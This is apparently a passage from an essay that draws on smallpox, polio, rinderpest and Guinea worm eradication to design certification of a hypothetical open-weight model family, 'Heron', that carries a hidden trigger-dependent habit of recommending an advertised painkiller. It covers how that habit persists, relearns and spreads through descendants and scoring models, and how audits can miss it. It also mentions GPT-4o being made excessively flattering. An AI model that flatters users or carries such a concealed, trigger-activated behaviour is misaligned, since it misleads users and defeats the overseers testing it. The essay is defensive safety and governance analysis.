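In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, excessively flattering, and OpenAI returned its users to the previous version. In August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which later reached more than three million downloads a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have reversed the gpt-oss-120b release in the same way.

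Part of the reason is that copies of a model last. Hamilton and colleagues note that some rinderpest stocks have probably died in freezers during power cuts, but a weight file on a disconnected disk needs no power. The developer also cannot make people install a correction. The number of copies makes this worse. If a model has been downloaded six million times and just one download in a million leads to a copy that someone later shares, there will be six new sources.

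Withdrawal still has some value. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from the main hosting sites a significant barrier for many casual users, although a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. In Dahlem terms, a developer who withdraws an open-weight model can work toward control, or toward elimination in a defined area, such as the models on one site. The developer cannot achieve extinction or be assured that checks can safely stop.

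A developer has the best chance to limit the problem before releasing the model. It can first give access to a small group and look for unwanted behavior while it can still take the model back. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's servers, so that no user has a complete copy. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer can also build a hidden signature, called a *watermark*, into the weights to help people recognize copies later. This could make the list of descendants more complete, though heavy modification might erase the watermark, and it would not stop anyone from using a carrier.

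### Keeping a few carriers under guard

Even a company that could delete every carrier would have a reason to keep some. Certifiers need known carriers to measure how often a test misses one, and the planted controls they would otherwise use can be more fragile or easier to detect than real carriers. The old Heron is also the reference for comparing weights, outputs and activations. Without it, a certifier who found a suspicious model in 2030 would struggle to tell whether it belonged to the family.

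Rinderpest offers precedents both for and against keeping stored virus. King and colleagues point out that the only published version of one widely used kind of genetic test for the virus dates from after eradication, so it never went through the worldwide testing that earlier methods did. Researchers needed stored material to check it. Experiments after eradication also showed that vaccinating cattle with the related sheep and goat virus does not protect them against rinderpest, which persuaded authorities to maintain and even expand their reserves of rinderpest vaccine. Hamilton and colleagues nevertheless see minimal value in keeping the virus for research, and the Birmingham outbreak showed that virus stocks kept for research can cause disease.

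Whether keeping a copy is worth the risk depends on the model. If thousands of people have already downloaded Heron, one more copy in a locked archive adds practically no risk. Keeping a carrier that was never public adds more, especially if its behavior is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the most capable attackers. The company should keep such a carrier only if planted controls cannot replace it.

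The collection can be small. For Heron, it might include the original, one descendant made by each of the four routes, and a few planted controls with different triggers. Rinderpest authorities approve some facilities for virus and others only for vaccines. A company could similarly store the carriers separately from the test questions, so that nobody can secretly train a model to pass. Outside testers could send questions to the guarded models and request retraining experiments without receiving the weights.

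The models' answers need guarding too, because the calibration program could create a new carrier if a tester's logs end up in a training set. Every answer should therefore have a label that excludes it from training, and the company should periodically check that its data filters detect the label. The company should also set a date for deciding whether each carrier is still worth keeping, because such decisions are easy to postpone. More than 45 years after the eradication of smallpox, the World Health Assembly has still not agreed to destroy the last two stocks of the virus.

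## Deciding, issuing, and withdrawing the certificate

Once certifiers have tested Heron's family and secured the copies they could find, someone outside the company should decide whether the evidence is good enough, because the company gains from a certificate and holds most of the evidence. In disease eradication, countries gather the evidence and outside commissions judge it.

### How commissions certified the end of smallpox

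The Global Commission for the Certification of Smallpox Eradication concluded in December 1979 that smallpox had been eradicated, just after the minimum wait of two years from the last natural case. It used evidence from 200 countries but scrutinized some more closely than others. According to Breman, 121 countries with 1.5 billion people submitted written statements, while international commissions visited the other 79, which had twice as many people. Smallpox had been endemic in 35 of those 79 during the eradication program, and the other 44 were at special risk.

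Health workers collected 17,000 specimens for laboratories to test, since chickenpox and monkeypox can look like smallpox. The rewards for reporting cases also made a lack of reports stronger evidence that there were no cases, because anyone who had seen one had a reason to come forward.

For Heron, a certifier could accept signed statements from the owners of low-risk descendants, send inspectors to the hospital, and pay for the first confirmed report of each model that still recommends the painkiller. Most reports would probably be false alarms, such as a model naming the brand because the user asked about it, so the certifier would need a standard test to check each report.

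### Looking for scars

Smallpox left many survivors with pitted scars on their faces. By looking for scars, survey teams could learn about infections that nobody had reported at the time. In India, national teams and the visiting International Commission examined almost two million people in 1977:

| Age group | Examined by national teams | With scars | Examined by the International Commission | With scars |
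|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool children | 271,897 | 0 | 3,139 | 0 |
| School-age children | 224,297 | 38 | 26,665 | 18 |
| Adults | 1,451,125 | 650 | 14,307 | 94 |

All the scars came from infections before 1975. The preschool children were the most informative group because a scar on any of them would have meant a fairly recent infection. By the rule of three, finding no scars among 271,897 of them means fewer than about 1 preschool child in 90,000 had one, provided the sample was random and the teams noticed every scar.

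The national teams may have missed some scars. The commission found scars on about 1 adult in 150, while the teams found them on 1 in 2,200. The commission may have visited places where smallpox had been more common. But if missed scars account for the whole difference, the teams noticed only 1 scar in 15, and the limit for preschool children would be about 1 in 6,000. A commission should therefore repeat part of the testing itself, even when the original testers are honest.

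Scar surveys can also show how well a reporting system works. In Bangladesh, they indicated that health workers had been reporting fewer than 5% of smallpox cases before the eradication program began.

The behavior can also leave lasting traces in a model. Some student models in the owl experiment had stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted toward owls. A corrected model may relearn the behavior unusually fast. Even a deleted model can leave traces in the data it generated and in the models derived from it.

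For Heron, the equivalent of the preschool children would be models whose builders started work after the company released its correction. A certifier would expect traces of the painkiller habit in older models. If newer models also have them, people are still building from the old Heron or its data, or the correction is too shallow. If a survey of traces identifies 40 models that once recommended the painkiller, but users had complained about only two of them, then complaints reveal about 5% of carriers.

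A trace of the unwanted behavior may mean that a model still has the behavior and could pass it on to models derived from it, so the certifier should follow up every trace with a relearning test.

### Polio's three levels of review

Polio certification has national, regional and global bodies, which Datta, Tangermann and colleagues (2017) describe in *National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication*. Each country has a committee of clinicians, virologists and public health experts. The committee reports every year on surveillance, laboratories, vaccination, containment and any "silent areas" from which no reports arrive, but it can't declare its own country free of polio.

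A regional commission reviews these reports and decides whether to certify the whole region. Countries never receive certificates of their own, presumably because the virus crosses borders easily. The chairs of the six regional commissions form the global commission, which can declare the world free of wild poliovirus once all six regions have certificates.

The World Health Organization appoints independent experts as regional and global commissioners. They may not belong to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, and they apply criteria agreed in advance. However, the World Health Organization is itself a GPEI partner, so it is not fully independent of the campaign. Reviewers are less independent at the national level, where each polio program appoints the committee that reviews it. In countries with few experts, committee members may also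 sit on the panel that classifies doubtful cases, and so review their own decisions.

Certified regions still need oversight. National committees continue to send annual updates, and regional commissions are supposed to identify new threats. But the commission for the Americas stopped working after it certified its region in 1994 and resumed only in 2014. A certificate for models needs a body that will still exist and have a budget when somebody reports a carrier three years later.

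### Who could judge a model family

The company behind Heron could do the work of a national committee, gathering training records, test results and the list of descendants. The hospital could do the same for its own model. Deciding who should judge this evidence is harder, because no single organization has everything the job requires.

A hosting site can see which public models exist and when their files change, but it depends on publishers for its business. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute has experience testing models but no authority over a hospital in another country. University researchers have developed many of the methods but usually lack access to private models. Commercial auditors can get that access by signing confidentiality agreements, but they need the companies they audit to hire them again.

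A commission could draw members from all four groups, and its rules would keep the company from controlling the result. The company would pay into a fund but have no say in choosing the auditors. The commission would write the test questions, create the planted-behavior controls and decide which models to test. It would also announce each review before starting it and publish the outcome, even when it refused a certificate. Otherwise a company could hire several auditors and release only the favorable report.

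Auditors can download open-weight models, and they could test private ones on the owner's machines. A dishonest owner could substitute a cleaner model, so the auditors would need to supervise the machine and check the file's digital fingerprint. If an owner refuses access, the commission should count the model as untested, however good the owner's reputation. Similarly, good figures from the rest of Nigeria couldn't make up for the places that health workers couldn't reach.

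### When to stop testing

A commission can always ask for another round of tests. To decide whether it should, it can compare the cost of the tests with the cost of being wrong. Meletis and colleagues describe this as the third generation of standards for disease surveillance, after surveillance sensitivity and the probability of freedom. The *expected cost of error* is the probability that infection is present but undetected, multiplied by the cost of the consequences:

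total cost = cost of testing + (probability of an undetected carrier × cost of a wrong certificate)

Researchers have used this approach to compare two ways of inspecting Danish pork for tuberculosis. Others, working on fox control, considered costs in deciding when to declare an eradication successful.

Suppose the certifier has tested all 1,050 known descendants of Heron once, with a test that catches 60% of carriers, and found none. If the odds were even before testing, there is still a 32% probability that at least one of the family's 1,200 models is a carrier. Suppose also that wrongly declaring the family free of carriers would cost $1 million, mostly in harm to patients and repairs to models that people built because they trusted the certificate.

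Each further round costs $50,000 and uses a new method, such as a relearning test. A fifth of carriers escape every method, and each round has an independent 75% chance of catching any of the others that are on the list. (This matches the 60% for one round, since 75% of four-fifths is 60%.)

| Decision | Cost of further tests | Probability of an undetected carrier | Expected cost of error | Total |
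|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify now | $0 | 32.2% | $322,000 | $322,000 |
| One more round | $50,000 | 23.3% | $233,000 | $283,000 |
| Two more rounds | $100,000 | 21.1% | $211,000 | $311,000 |

One more round is the cheapest choice. It has about a 9% chance of finding a carrier that the first round missed, which saves $89,000 on average. The table leaves out the cost of correcting that carrier. A second extra round would save only $22,000, less than half its price, because most of the remaining carriers are either unlisted or undetectable by any of the methods.

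The answer depends heavily on the cost of a wrong certificate. If that cost is $10 million, the second extra round would save about $220,000 and be well worth doing. The company has a reason to choose a low estimate of that cost, because it pays for the tests while patients would suffer much of the harm. The commission should therefore set the estimate itself before seeing any results, and check whether one ten times higher would change the decision. For a behavior that could kill people, it should probably also require a minimum probability of freedom, regardless of the calculation.

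The rule also covers only when to stop testing. After the extra round, a certificate for the whole family would still have an expected error cost of $233,000. The certificate could save users money, for instance by letting them drop their own checks, but if it would save them less than $233,000, the commission should refuse it or narrow the claim.

### The withdrawal of type 2 polio vaccine

A certificate can be correct and still lead to a bad decision. The global commission declared wild type 2 poliovirus eradicated in September 2015, and nobody has shown that the declaration was wrong. The following spring, health authorities stopped using the oral vaccine against type 2, and outbreaks of type 2 polio followed.

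The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* (Thompson and Kalkowska, 2020) explains how it can cause outbreaks. The virus can spread from a vaccinated child to other people, and where few people are immune, it can keep spreading until it loses the mutations that weaken it and behaves like wild virus. According to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*, the type 2 component caused over 90% of the resulting paralysis cases. With the wild type 2 virus gone, the vaccine seemed to be the only remaining source of type 2 polio.

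In April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched within two weeks to an oral polio vaccine without type 2. Sutter called this a major achievement in the World Health Organization article *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. But vaccine-derived type 2 viruses later caused outbreaks, and children born after the switch had no intestinal immunity to them. The injected vaccine protects children from paralysis but doesn't provide that immunity, so they can still pass the virus on. Health workers responded to the outbreaks with oral vaccine against type 2, which put more of the live virus into circulation.

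GPEI's *DRAFT Switch Report* (2024), written by experts who evaluated the switch for the campaign, calls it "an unqualified failure" and counts 53 countries that type 2 outbreaks had reached in nearly eight years. Some safety conditions were not in place when the switch went ahead. GPEI's accompanying *Annex A* (2024) marks as "not met" the requirement for at least one dose of injected vaccine in every country that used the oral one. Large amounts of type 2 vaccine also remained in storage, although the annex links only one outbreak definitely to leftover vaccine.

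WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) reports that vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralyzed 396 people in 2023, 448 in 2024 and 228 in 2025. For 2026, it lists 80 as of 11 August, compared with 18 cases of wild polio.

Declaring a single outbreak over is also difficult. In August 2026, after technical assessments, WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (2026) announced that transmission had stopped in five countries. Uganda was one of them, according to Paul's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (2026). On 3 November, two sewage samples from Kampala, Uganda's capital, contained vaccine-derived type 2 virus, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026). Either the assessors missed a surviving chain of transmission or the virus came from elsewhere. Both are possible, as neighboring countries have outbreaks.

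The corrected Heron could turn out to be the equivalent of the vaccine. Suppose the company persuades thousands of people to switch to it, but the correction only suppresses the painkiller habit. Each copy then carries a weakened form of the habit, which fine-tuning or quantization could restore. A commission might correctly certify that nobody uses the old Heron anymore, but if hosting sites and clinics then dropped their filters, users could see the painkiller recommendation again from descendants of the corrected version. Sending out more copies of the same correction would add to the problem.

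The claim should therefore cover the behavior arising from any source in the family, including the correction itself. A certificate should also specify which safeguards people may drop and which they must keep. Before anyone drops a filter, the commission should check that the corrected model passes relearning and quantization tests. It should not waive these conditions to meet a schedule.

### Guinea worm in dogs

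The campaign against Guinea worm encountered a host that nobody had been monitoring. People get the parasite by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans infected with its larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a meter long emerges through the skin. The campaign taught people to filter their water and kept patients out of ponds, which reduced human cases from an estimated 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 542 in 2012. Experts had considered the disease a good candidate for eradication partly because they knew of no important host besides humans.

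Chad had reported no cases of Guinea worm for about a decade when the disease reappeared in 2010. The new cases were scattered, and investigators often couldn't connect one to another. In 2012 they began to find the worm in dogs. By 2019 Chad was reporting nearly 2,000 infected dogs a year and fewer than 50 infected people. Health workers began asking villagers to tie up infected dogs, and to bury fish waste because dogs may pick up the larvae by eating raw fish or frogs. If health workers had counted only human cases, they could have concluded that the country was close to eliminating the disease.

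For Heron, the equivalent of the dogs would be a kind of model that certifiers don't think to test. Suppose a publisher once trained a small scoring program on Heron's judgments of medical answers and now uses it to train new chatbots. Nobody asks the scoring program about headaches, so it isn't on any list of chatbots to test. But it gives slightly higher scores to answers that name the painkiller, so the new chatbots gradually learn to name it too.

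The certifier would then see a pattern like the one in Chad, with scattered new carriers that have no known connection to Heron or to each other. The certifier should list every data set, scoring program and other tool the builders used, and look for any that the new carriers share. Retesting the known family wouldn't explain the new carriers.

### A certificate for Heron

Suppose the commission decides on one more round of tests, a relearning test, and again finds no carriers. The two rounds together detected 30 of 40 planted controls, which gives a combined sensitivity of 75%. The commission doubts that it could justify a claim about the whole family, so it certifies only the listed models and tolerates up to 1% of carriers that it hasn't found. The certificate could look like this:

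| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of the listed models are carriers. A carrier recommends the advertised brand in at least 1 in 100 answers to some realistic set of headache questions in which the user names no brand, or relearns the habit faster than a clean model. |
| Family list | 1,050 distinct weight files, identified by fingerprint, as of 31 May 2026. Publishers had declared 900 of them, and a comparison of weights found the rest. |
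| Estimated gap | About 150 more public models (110 to 190). Nobody has estimated the number of private models or undeclared distilled models. |
| Testing | Two rounds on every listed model, from 1 June to 31 October 2026, without filters or added instructions. No carriers found. |
| Test sensitivity | 75% for both rounds together (95% interval: 59% to 87%), including controls with triggers unknown to the testers. |
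| Surveillance sensitivity | If 11 listed models were carriers: over 99.9% if the tests miss each one independently, but 75% if all of them share one trigger. |
| Probability of freedom | From a prior of 50%: over 99.9% with independent misses, 80% with a shared trigger. With a shared trigger, priors of 10% and 90% give 31% and 97%. |
| Copies held | The old Heron, four of its descendants and six planted controls, in a guarded archive. An unknown number of private downloads. |
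| Safeguards that must stay | Filters in medical services; tests of every new descendant. |
| Issue and expiry | Issued 1 December 2026; expires 31 May 2027. |
| Ends coverage of one model | Any change to its file. Models made from it by merging, fine-tuning, quantization or distillation are not covered. |
| Voids the whole certificate | A confirmed carrier on the list; a newly discovered trigger, in any related model, that the tests did not include; more than 190 unlisted public models; a newly found branch that contains a carrier. |

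A clinic can use this certificate to choose a model to try out, but dropping its own filter would be unwise. The 80% figure is the more cautious guide. A reader who thinks the correction often fails, and so starts from the 10% prior, will find the evidence unconvincing.

The certificate needs an expiry date because people will tend to read a certificate for 1,050 files as covering Heron's whole family, which keeps growing. After the two rounds, the probability that the whole family has no carriers is 74%. Assuming the same 2% monthly chance of a new carrier as before, that probability falls to 66% in six months. Better tests may also become available, and an expiry date gives the company a reason to let the commission use them.

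A new merge needs its own test even if both parents are on the list, but it doesn't affect the parents' results. A new trigger casts doubt on every result. The limit of 190 unlisted models is the top of the estimated range. If certifiers find more than that, the two lists probably missed the same kinds of models, and the size of the family is unknown.

### Withdrawing it

Suppose that in February a user in Brazil reports that the phone version, which is on the list, recommends the painkiller when asked in Portuguese. The commission should suspend the certificate as soon as it has a plausible report, and announce the suspension. It can then check the fingerprint of the user's file, confirm that no instructions or later training caused the recommendation, and repeat the questions on its own copy. If the user had fine-tuned the model, the report would concern a different file, and the commission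 could reinstate the certificate after checking whether the original relearns the habit too easily.

If the commission confirms the case, it should withdraw the certificate for all 1,050 models, even though it has found a problem in only one. The claim allowed for a few undetected carriers, but a detected carrier may share its trigger with many other models. The commission should notify hosting sites and the owners of listed models, and leave the old certificate online with the reason for its withdrawal, so that people who relied on it can find out what went wrong.

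Correcting the phone version wouldn't be enough to restore the certificate. The commission would first have to learn why two rounds of tests had missed the behavior, then test the other models for the same trigger. It should also keep a guarded copy of the uncorrected phone version among its controls, because a real carrier of the behavior that has already passed the tests is an especially good check on future tests.
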